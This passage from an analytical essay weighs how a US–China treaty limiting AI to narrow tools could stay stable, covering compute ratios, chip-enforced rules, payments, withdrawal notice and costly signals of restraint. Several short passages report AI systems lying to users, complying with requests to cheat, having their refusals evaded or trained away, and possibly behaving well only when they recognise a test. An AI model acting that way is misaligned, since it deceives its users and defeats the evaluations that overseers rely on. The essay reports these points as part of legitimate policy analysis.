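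These caps can be dangerous for the leaders who accept them. In 1930 a nationalist shot Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, after his government signed the London naval treaty. Chadefaux adds that a military faction might come to power and abandon a schedule of reductions, so a rival may doubt the schedule from the start.

### Ratio limits on computing power

A limit on each country's total computing power would affect industry and research as well as the armed forces. Tracking the supply of chips would be enough to enforce it. Limits on individual training runs would do less to preserve the balance of power, because the state with more chips could use them to look for better algorithms.

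Agreeing on the ratio would be difficult. China would probably refuse to make its estimated share of just over 5 per cent permanent. Equal ceilings, like those Japan demanded for its navy, would let China catch up and make the United States the declining side. A compromise might raise China's share gradually, but each increase would strengthen China's position in the next negotiation.

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) uses the model of small territorial concessions described earlier to work out how far such a process can go. Suppose war costs each side the equivalent of 5 points a year, and one state can make take-it-or-leave-it demands. If territory had no effect on military strength, that state could take 5 points at once. If its chance of winning equals its share of territory, it can take only a quarter of a point a year, because its opponent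 knows that each loss will weaken it in every later round. In this second case, the losses continue until the opponent has nothing left.

How far concessions go depends on how sharply military strength changes with resources when the two sides are nearly equal. If a small gain in resources brings a large gain in strength, the state that starts out larger gradually absorbs the smaller one. Otherwise, concessions stop at a roughly equal division.

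The effect of computing power on the shift depends on how quickly strength grows with it. If strength grew with the square root of computing power, as research capacity does in Gan's model, a state with 5 per cent of two countries' chips would have about 19 per cent of their combined strength. Concessions would then tend towards an even split, which would reassure China but give the United States a reason to refuse the first concession. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, a small advantage in chips might instead compound, and the process could end in American dominance. A tool-only treaty makes this less likely because it bans general AI.

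Fearon found that if the smallest possible concession is a fixed amount, a sufficiently patient state may fight rather than make it, even if the amount looks trivial. Small, frequent changes in chip quotas are therefore safer than transferring a whole chip factory or giving the lagging state access to a new generation of chips all at once.

Other countries complicate any ratio. If the United States limits its computing power to reassure China, it becomes weaker relative to Russia and every other country. Chadefaux shows that this can make a concession too damaging to make, even when both parties know everything about each other. A treaty could limit third countries as well. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council of the United States and China governs the agreement at first and can later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. Adding members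 would reduce the third-party problem but make the ratios harder to negotiate.

### Rules built into the chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a proposed way to build enforcement of such limits into AI chips. Each chip would come with a secure processor that could prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking an agreed rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, from April 2025, describes how they could be used to preserve a balance of power. The processors could cap the size of training runs, or block a new model from running until its developer had shared it with other states. They could also give each bloc a veto over the others' computing. A lagging state would rarely need to use the veto, because the threat would give it leverage to make the leader slow down or share technology.

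Rules built into chips can reduce the gain from defecting first because no government could switch them off alone. A state that wanted to leave would have to make new chips without the secure processor that enforces them, which would give its rivals time to respond. In the basic design, every major state has to sign each change to the rules, so the lagging state would be guaranteed a say even if it fell further behind.

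But the same rules could increase the gain from secret cheating. A state that found a way around them could use its chips freely while its rivals' chips stayed locked, then refuse to sign any change that would release them. A software flaw might unlock huge numbers of chips at once, whereas physical tampering has to be done chip by chip. In an agreement based on verification alone, a state that caught its rival cheating could abandon the limits immediately. The report therefore judges that verification alone would probably be more stable, except in a world where a few hours of rule-breaking could be decisive, which it doesn't find plausible at present.

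A simple model in the report shows how much the head start matters. It sets the value of continued cooperation at 1 and treats losing the race as worth nothing. Defection doesn't pay as long as

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (defector's chance of winning) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as the first party to defect has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that limit falls to 56 per cent, and even a modest head start could break the agreement.

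These figures assume that cooperation preserves the current balance of power, but a tool-only treaty may not. If the lagging state expected staying in the treaty to be worth only 0.7, the limit in the first case would fall from 74 to 52 per cent. Even if locked chips prevented cheating, the state could still have a reason to leave, although a state that far behind may doubt that it could win a race.

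Both sides would have to trust the hardware. Rival blocs could each supply a processor for every chip, which would run only when both processors agreed. Inspectors could also test finished chips at random. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of detecting an attempt to slip in 1,000 compromised chips. Older chips without these processors would still need conventional monitoring.

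### Renegotiation tied to a measured gap

Scheduled talks let a treaty adapt to unforeseen changes. In a July 2026 paper on how agreements to limit frontier AI should end, Finke found that none of the treaties surveyed specified what would have to be achieved before the whole treaty lapsed. Finke proposes a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to work out the conditions under which members can safely relax the limits. If the members can't agree on the organisation's conditions within the five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.

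A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but AI companies could spend the treaty's final year preparing to race and lobbying against renewal. The date also suits the leading state if it expects to be stronger by then, because the lagging state would have to accept worse terms or race from a weaker position.

The lagging state would be safer if the old limits continued until both sides agreed to change them. The proposal for hardware-enabled guarantees includes a version of this, in which every major state must sign a new rule but fewer signatures can extend the existing one. But a limit can then stay in force long after technical progress has made it useless or needlessly strict.

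A treaty could also call for talks whenever the measured gap between the two countries' tools grew by, say, three months. The lagging state could then raise the problem early, without accusing anyone of cheating. But the parties would first have to agree on how to measure the gap. Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, for example, are two months or eight, depending on the benchmarks used. Both sides might also perform badly on purpose, the leader to hide its advantage and the lagging state to claim compensation. Counts of chips and deployed systems are harder to manipulate, but they are a weaker measure of software quality.

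The size of the American lead affects whether states sign, and Finke argues that their incentives may depend sensitively on it. If the lead were larger than seven months, Finke would expect more weight on conditions that closely track the real danger, even if they are harder to verify and have less precedent. This assumes that the leader cares mainly about the risks of AI. A leader that cared more about its advantage could use the leverage from a larger lead to obtain vague conditions and later interpret them in its own favour.

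A more basic problem in the chip report's model is that the leading state may not sign at all. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race and values winning at 1.5. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.08 to it, so it would reject an agreement worth 1. With a 20 per cent chance, racing is worth 0.96 and it would sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the lagging state could offer concessions to bring a reluctant leader in, but that is the state the treaty's later terms are supposed to protect.

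### Payments and borrowing

Payments can offset a shift without limiting anyone's tools. If they grow with the gap, which seems fair, the largest fall due when the leader has the least reason to pay. In the earlier example, the lagging state can't believe a promise of 40 a year, because from next year the leader will concede at most 20. A rising schedule can therefore compensate for a small shift, but a large shift requires much of the money at the start.

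The leader may not have that much. In the same example, it needs 220 this year but has only 100. It could borrow the other 120 and pay the interest from the 80 a year it expects to secure later. If it paid only the interest, permanently, it would prefer borrowing to fighting now as long as the interest rate was no higher than about 23 per cent.

In *War with Sovereign Debt*, Krainin, Ramsay and Wang describe a rising state in this position as short of cash but not insolvent. In their illustration, the state will have an even chance of winning a war after the shift, and a war costs half a year's benefits. The benefits it could secure in later years are worth about as much today as nine years of the entire stake. Models that ignore credit therefore leave out most of what the state could offer.

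Borrowing still fails if the shift is large enough. Suppose the lagging state's share would fall from 90 to 10 in a year, and conflict costs each side only 2 a year. The leader would have to borrow 1,432, more than fourteen times the yearly stake. It could then secure 88 a year, but at any interest rate above about 5.6 per cent it would do better to fight now than to borrow. Higher global interest rates can therefore make a preventive war more likely.

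Krainin and colleagues also find that an unlikely but extreme shift is more dangerous than a likely, moderate one of the same average size. The declining state worries about the average loss, but lenders may get their money back only if the borrower becomes stronger. Their example is a nuclear weapons programme, which has a low chance of success in any given period but a huge effect if it works. An AI project that might suddenly expose a rival's submarines would be hard to finance for the same reason, unless the state building it was already strong enough to repay the loan.

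The model relies on outside lenders, who can punish default by refusing further credit. The lagging state can't lend the money itself, because a leading state that would break a promise to pay it later would also default on the loan. Loans from other countries that a war might draw in don't reliably prevent war either. The United States can borrow enormous sums, but many of its potential lenders would be deeply involved in any conflict with China. Congress would also have to approve large payments to a rival.

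The leader could instead compensate the lagging state with technology. Chips that the lagging state already holds are a stronger guarantee than access to the leader's data centres, which the leader could cut off. Hardware-enabled guarantees might also let the leader share a finished tool in a form that it could not withdraw and the lagging state could not copy. Such transfers would narrow the gap as well as compensate for it, so the leader would have to consider how they might affect the next negotiation.

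### Notice periods

A notice period gives the remaining members time to respond before a departing state can resume banned work. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took that long to build. Most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required longer notice. New START required three months and the 1991 START treaty required six, while the Washington naval treaty required two years.

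Finke worries mainly that a country outside the agreement will suddenly get enough chips to compete, in which case the members need to be able to leave quickly. Between two members, the departing state has to give at least as much notice as the other needs to restart its own programme. The treaty should let the other state prepare during that time, while keeping the departing state's chips under inspection. Otherwise the departing state could use the time to build its lead.

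Notice may not be enough if everyone expects a quick reconciliation. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, argue that large, rapid shifts in power are necessary but not sufficient for war in their model. Peace fails when states can't deter a surprise attack by threatening a long fight, because each knows that the other will want to settle soon afterwards. The same could happen with a treaty if the leader would welcome the lagging state back within weeks, since the lagging state would then lose little by leaving suddenly. A minimum waiting period before a state could rejoin would increase that loss, but it might also prolong a race that both sides wanted to stop.

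States can also use notice of withdrawal as a bargaining tactic. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before it took effect, and withdrew again in 2003. Many other members still don't recognise the 2003 withdrawal. A tool-only treaty should therefore specify whether a state can cancel its notice, and whether the full notice period restarts if the state later decides to withdraw again.

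Leaving out the withdrawal clause would be riskier. Finke would omit it if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI, but also warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that gives them too little freedom. A government that sees its position worsening and has no legal way to leave may cheat instead.

Even a well-designed notice period removes only the advantage of surprise. In the earlier example, eliminating the three-year head start would lower the lagging state's average share only from about 0.27 to 0.25. That might change the state's decision in a close case, but permitted tools would still lower its share every year. A long notice period could even lead a state to decide to leave sooner, because it would have to announce its departure earlier to be free of the treaty before its rival's next advance.

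## Making the leading state's promise of restraint believable

Caps, ratios and payments can slow a shift in power or make up for part of it. For the rest, the lagging state has to rely on the leader's word that it won't exploit its growing strength. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as states, even if powerful AI made this easy.

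Patell and Guest argue that the leader would choose restraint for its own benefit, to avoid a preventive war. They note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. Their argument concerns general AI and a decisive strategic advantage, so it has to be adapted to a tool-only treaty. A leader whose only advantage is better tools would gain less by breaking its promise, which makes the promise easier to keep. But the lagging state fears worse terms as well as destruction, so the leader would also have to promise not to change the agreed division of benefits.

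### Future gains and changing intentions

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The first, the power shift problem, is that the leader's future gains may outweigh any loss it accepts today. A fine that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has made many times larger. The second is that good behaviour now is weak evidence of how a state would act once other countries could no longer restrain it.

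Permitted tools should make this problem milder. A leader whose share rises by a few points a year still needs trade and allies, so a penalty that would hurt it today will probably still hurt in ten years.

The type shift problem is that the leading state's aims may change. In signalling theory, a state's "type" is a characteristic that others can't observe, here how much it would want to exploit an advantage. The standard models assume that type stays fixed, but elections and appointments bring in new people, and officials may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

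The model in *Demonstrating Restraint* gives a limit on how much of this risk a rival will accept. Suppose the lagging state would lose 10 by attacking now and 100 if the leader trampled it later. Even if it is sure that today's leaders are sincere, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance of a change is at most 10/100, or 10 per cent. Under a tool-only treaty, the worst outcome might be a loss of 20, which raises the limit to 50 per cent. But a much smaller risk is enough to make the lagging state leave the treaty peacefully. If it would lose only 2 by leaving and would avoid the loss of 20, it will stay only if it thinks the chance of a change is at most 10 per cent.

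### Why an aggressive leader would also pay

A costly signal is an action that makes a promise more believable because taking the action has a cost. Patell and Guest use four kinds from a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek. The kinds differ in when the leading state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what that state does later.

- A leader pays a sunk cost at once, whatever it does afterwards.
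- It pays instalment costs later, also whatever it does. Quek's example is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory.
- It ties its hands by arranging a future loss that it will suffer only if it breaks its promise, such as damage to its reputation.
- It pays a reducible cost at once but can recover it by behaving as promised.

In the model, the leader sends a signal, and the lagging state sees it and decides whether to attack. If it doesn't attack, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose an attack gives each side a payoff of -10, and peace without exploitation gives each side zero. An aggressive leader would gain 50 by exploiting its advantage, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

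A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the attack. An aggressive leader would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the attack and also gain the 50. The lagging state therefore learns nothing from seeing the leader accept a sunk cost of 9. Raising it to 30 would not help, since a restrained leader would rather face the attack. The problem doesn't depend on a decisive advantage, because an aggressive leader that stood to gain only 5 would still accept up to 15.

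The table shows what each kind of cost does to an aggressive leader's choice once the lagging state has decided not to attack.

| Signal | Payoff from exploiting the advantage | Payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost of 9 | 41 | −9 |
| Instalments worth 9 | 41 | −9 |
| Tied hands, with a penalty of 60 | −10 | 0 |
| Reducible cost of 60, refunded for good behaviour | −10 | 0 |

With sunk or instalment costs, the leading state is still 50 better off exploiting its lead than holding back. Tied hands and reducible costs can make holding back the better choice, provided the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from exploitation. Aggressive and restrained leaders would then both make the promise and keep it. The lagging state still wouldn't know which kind of leader it faced, but it could rely on the promise from either.

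An aggressive leader would reveal itself only in an unusual case. It would have to prefer attacking now to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it expected the rival to catch up and threaten it later. The penalty would also have to be large enough to make exploiting the advantage worse for the leader than attacking.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the lagging state's share from conflict falls from 40 to 10 over a year, as in the earlier example. The leader could then secure 80 a year by fighting. It would keep a promise to take only 60 if fighting cost it a further 20 a year.

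Preventing a breakdown takes a much smaller extra penalty, about 6.3 a year, which would bring the sum in the breakdown condition down to 1. The leader could then credibly concede the full 100 in the first year and up to 26.3 a year after that, just enough to match what the lagging state could get by acting now. As before, this depends on the lagging state receiving some of what peace saves.

Reputation may not supply even the smaller penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States profited. But they cite a survey experiment which suggests that a state's fear of losing its reputation can make its assurances credible. Reputation is more promising for permitted tools than for superintelligence, because a state that led only in tools would still need other countries. But much of what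 it might do with better tools would break no explicit promise. If it used its stronger position to bargain harder over drug prices or chip designs, other countries might see that as ordinary diplomacy.

### Political measures a leader could take now

Several measures in *Demonstrating Restraint* would make an American decision to exploit an advantage slower or more visible. The government could appoint officials with records of restraint, which helps only if foreign governments notice and expect those officials to stay. Where AI contributed to a weapon, the government could end the practice of telling only a handful of members of Congress about certain secret weapons programmes. Congress could also insist on being consulted before a first strike, an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

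Depending on their wording, such laws might not cover an AI-enabled first strike. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict partly as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve few people and last only a few hours. Exceptions for covert action can also keep most of Congress uninformed for long periods.

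Diplomatic promises are easy to make, so a rival will discount them. Regular meetings still partly address the type shift problem, because they let the lagging state keep checking whether the leader's aims have changed. They also let the leader learn whether others believe its promises. Some other measures could backfire. For example, a public rule about AI-designed weapons might suggest that the government expects to have some soon.

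A government's promise would also have to cover its companies. According to research cited by Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as an extension of American state power. Under a tool-only treaty, companies would probably produce most of the growth that worries the lagging state, and a law on first strikes wouldn't affect how they use that growth.

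A leading state might also hesitate to prove that it can bind itself. Once rivals know that it can credibly promise to respect their sovereignty, they may press it for other promises that it has good reason to refuse. Patell and Guest leave open how to keep such demands within reasonable limits.

### Deposits and automatic penalties

The leader could make the penalty material by placing assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the leader kept its promise. This is a reducible cost, and in principle the parties could make it as large as they needed. In the example, a deposit worth about 127 would prevent the breakdown, and one worth 400 would make the permanent promise of 40 a year believable. Even the smaller deposit is worth more than the entire stake the two states divide each year, which is 100.

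If the deposit were returned on a fixed date, the leader could wait until it had the money back and then break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit instead of money. For as long as the promise lasted, the leader would keep the chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But chips lose value as better ones appear, so the leader would have to keep adding new ones.

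A strong enough leader might also take its deposit back by force. To do so, it would have to attack the host and the lagging state at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips. That would be harder than attacking only one of them.

Automatic degradation would remove the need for a host. For example, a device might cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected that their owner had launched a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a diplomatic version of this. If a party reported serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. This kind of penalty is only partly automatic because other governments have to carry it out.

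A device would not have that weakness, but it could make disastrous mistakes. A rival might forge evidence of a strike so that the device disables the leader's data centres just before the rival attacks. An override would guard against this, but the leader could use it to escape punishment. The leader might also build new systems without the device. Patell and Guest consider all of these mechanisms speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

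### Weapons that can only defend

The leader could instead give up the ability to attack. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. One version uses "active shields", which are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, such as an interceptor that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in 1987.

Shields would reassure the lagging state only if it could check that their limits were real and that the leader was not building unrestricted replacements. They would also have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal, since the leader could otherwise attack with the rest. And they would have to be impossible for either side to fool. The leader would have a motive to feed its own shields false evidence of an attack, and its rival would have a motive to hide a real one. Each state would also favour technical rules that it secretly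 knew how to evade.

Simpler limits should be harder to fool. Disabling a missile when it enters a rival's airspace requires only its location, whereas determining whether a weapon's owner is the victim of an attack requires interpreting a complicated situation. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launch, so states are willing to lock some of their most important weapons. But those locks constrain individual officers, and a lock on a shield would have to constrain the government that owns it.

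Active shields would help with only some of the shifts in power that permitted tools could cause. They might make a new missile or drone force less threatening, but they would do nothing about a submarine-tracking network that passes targets to older weapons. They also would not limit the growth of the leader's industry.

### Limits on what AI systems can or will do

A leader could also guarantee that its AI systems lack dangerous capabilities, such as designing decisive new weapons, or that they would refuse to use those capabilities even on its own orders. Patell and Guest give four objections, most of which are less serious for narrow tools than for general models.

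Developers can't yet make general models refuse reliably, and users often find ways around the refusals. Here the operator is the government that the guarantee is supposed to constrain. With access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it could train the refusals away for little money. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns more generally that such models fail in new ways, are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, and have lied to their users. A narrow tool can't refuse an order on principle, but it can carry out fewer harmful orders. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes can't run a cyber campaign, even if the government orders one.

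Verification is the second difficulty. The lagging state would have to know that the systems it can see are safe and that no hidden ones exist. For the reasons given earlier, a hidden general model would be easier to rule out than a small targeting program.

The third objection is that even if an AI system refused to help anyone attack, its dual-use discoveries in materials or electronics could lead to weapons that worked without it. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this would also block much useful research. Narrow tools have no advantage here, because such discoveries are one of the main reasons to permit them.

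Finally, AI systems help to build their successors, so a guarantee would have to prevent each system from helping to create one without the same guarantee. Patell and Guest consider this extremely difficult. They also consider it dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and because someone could use the same method to lock in bad principles. Narrow tools contribute less to designing their replacements, but the engineers who design those replacements can leave out the limits.

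It is probably easier to limit what a single narrow tool can do than which requests a general model will carry out, but it is no easier to limit what a government can do with a hundred narrow tools and people to coordinate them. The most useful guarantees would cover particular combinations of software and hardware, such as a sensor network that physically can't observe certain patrol areas.

### AI systems that follow treaties

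In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that states deploy AI agents that obey orders unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. They intend this partly to address a lagging state's doubt that promises to share the benefits of AI will be kept.

Before acting, such an agent would search the treaty for rules that might apply and consider plausible interpretations of them. It would then estimate how likely the action was to violate the treaty, and refuse if the risk exceeded a limit, which the treaty itself might set. Because AI can read very long documents, the treaty could contain separate rules for individual military bases or undersea cables.

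The proposal also responds to the danger of AI agents that are loyal to their government but indifferent to law. Governments now depend on people to carry out their orders, and some of those people will refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or worry about prosecution. Such agents would do none of this. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier blog post, argues that lawless agents would make it harder to agree today on how to behave after general AI arrives. Narrow tools could also weaken the safeguard that human objections provide, since a targeting program may replace dozens of analysts who could have objected.

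AI's legal ability is improving. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in an international law competition, where they scored average to superior, with a few nearly perfect scores. But the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the writing. In another test, models correctly described how to establish a rule of customary international law but then failed to use that method. An agent might likewise reach the answer its government wanted and present a respectable argument for it. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that treaty members could test agents on many cases until they accepted the results, even without understanding how the agents reached them. This would not solve the problem of an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

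This idea would be especially hard to use in a tool-only treaty, because an agent that can apply a treaty to unfamiliar situations is a fairly general system. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow existing general models to keep running, so states might use one to approve or block orders to narrower tools. A stricter treaty might ban general models, including the one meant to enforce it.

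Treaty-following agents would also be better at preventing forbidden actions than at enforcing promises to share chips or revenue. An agent can refuse to launch a cyberattack, but it can't make a government keep sharing if the government can switch it off, and Maas and Olasunkanmi think states should keep the ability to switch agents off at a moment's notice. The leading state could also give the forbidden order to a person, or to an ordinary program that isn't designed to follow the treaty. These agents would therefore help most where AI had become so central to government that working around them was slow and obvious.

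### Whether rivals can build trust

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, and that an American promise to use it peacefully wouldn't reassure Russia. They propose relying instead on threats of sabotage, which they expect to lead eventually to cooperation. In their view, governments won't rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless someone can detect and stop violations.

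Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks the possibility that states could deliberately build trust. Mazarr would start with formal commitments by the United States and China not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Both countries would also become more open about their intentions and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest a plan to subjugate the other. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so the strategy also includes better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and enough resilience to retaliate after an attack.

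A pledge not to attack AI projects mainly constrains the state tempted to attack, which will often be the lagging one. It would reassure the leader but do little to ease the lagging state's fear of the terms it will face later. Restraint in how the leader uses its AI addresses that fear more directly, but it is the hardest commitment to define or enforce. The advice to keep investing has limited use for a state that is already investing all it can and still losing ground.

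Resilience can help a lagging state without requiring it to trust anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to focus on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open rather than on winning or slowing the race. It recommends a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons. If a lagging state did the same, the share it could expect from a conflict would fall more slowly, and it would lose less if the leading state broke its promise.

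CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026) recommends "restraint" in another sense, a foreign policy that avoids distant military commitments and concentrates on economic strength. On this view, a rival's lead in AI matters only if it is large enough to threaten a country's own security, and nuclear deterrence keeps the United States safe despite China's ambitions. China could reason the same way about an American lead. Like Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons, this is a better reason to doubt that a state would launch a preventive strike than to doubt that it would leave the treaty. CSIS also favours less punitive economic policies. A leading state that followed this advice would give its rival some evidence that it didn't intend to exploit every advantage.

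Hendrycks and Khoja have the better argument if one success could free the leader from all later punishment. A tool-only treaty is meant to prevent that, and threats of sabotage are poorly suited to lawful gains spread across thousands of companies. Their point about enforcement is still important, because the model of costly signals gives no reason to think sincerity alone would persuade a rival when an aggressive leader can imitate it. The dialogue the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 has no known system of verification or penalties, so it gives China little reason to believe an American promise about the 2030s.

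### Why partial reassurance may be enough

The leader's promise can prevent an attack even if the lagging state isn't certain of the leader's good intentions. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader is about to get one, and whether the leader would use it against others. Suppose the lagging state gives each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance of disaster is then 12.5 per cent. If the lagging state would lose 10 by attacking and 100 in the disaster, it will attack when the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent. The leader can prevent this by persuading it that the third chance is 40 per cent. If the lagging state were certain of the first two, the leader would have to bring the third down to 10 per cent.

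Permitted tools should leave much doubt about the first two. In February 2026, Mazarr wrote that most reports on Chinese thinking found no fear that China was approaching a moment of profound disadvantage. But in her collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do would cause more instability than the arrival of general AI itself, because it increases the risk of miscalculation. A lagging state that doubts the technology will be easier to reassure than one that believes in it but can't tell what the leader has built, which may assume the worst. The leader therefore has reason to show what its tools can't do, as well as to make promises about how it will use them.

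The promise may not have to last forever either. The lagging state may expect to catch up or gain some other advantage, and would need protection only until then. Even if its weakness were permanent, a temporary promise could be enough to keep it from acting now. In the example where its share from conflict falls from 40 to 10, a binding promise of 40 a year for 14 years would be enough if it could expect 20 a year afterwards. If the leader would keep the whole surplus afterwards, the promise would have to bind for 28 years. Three years would be enough if the leader handed over the full 100 each year and left its rival 20 a year after that. A deposit of AI chips stays useful for at least three years, but over 14 years the leader would have to replace it several times, each time from a stronger position.
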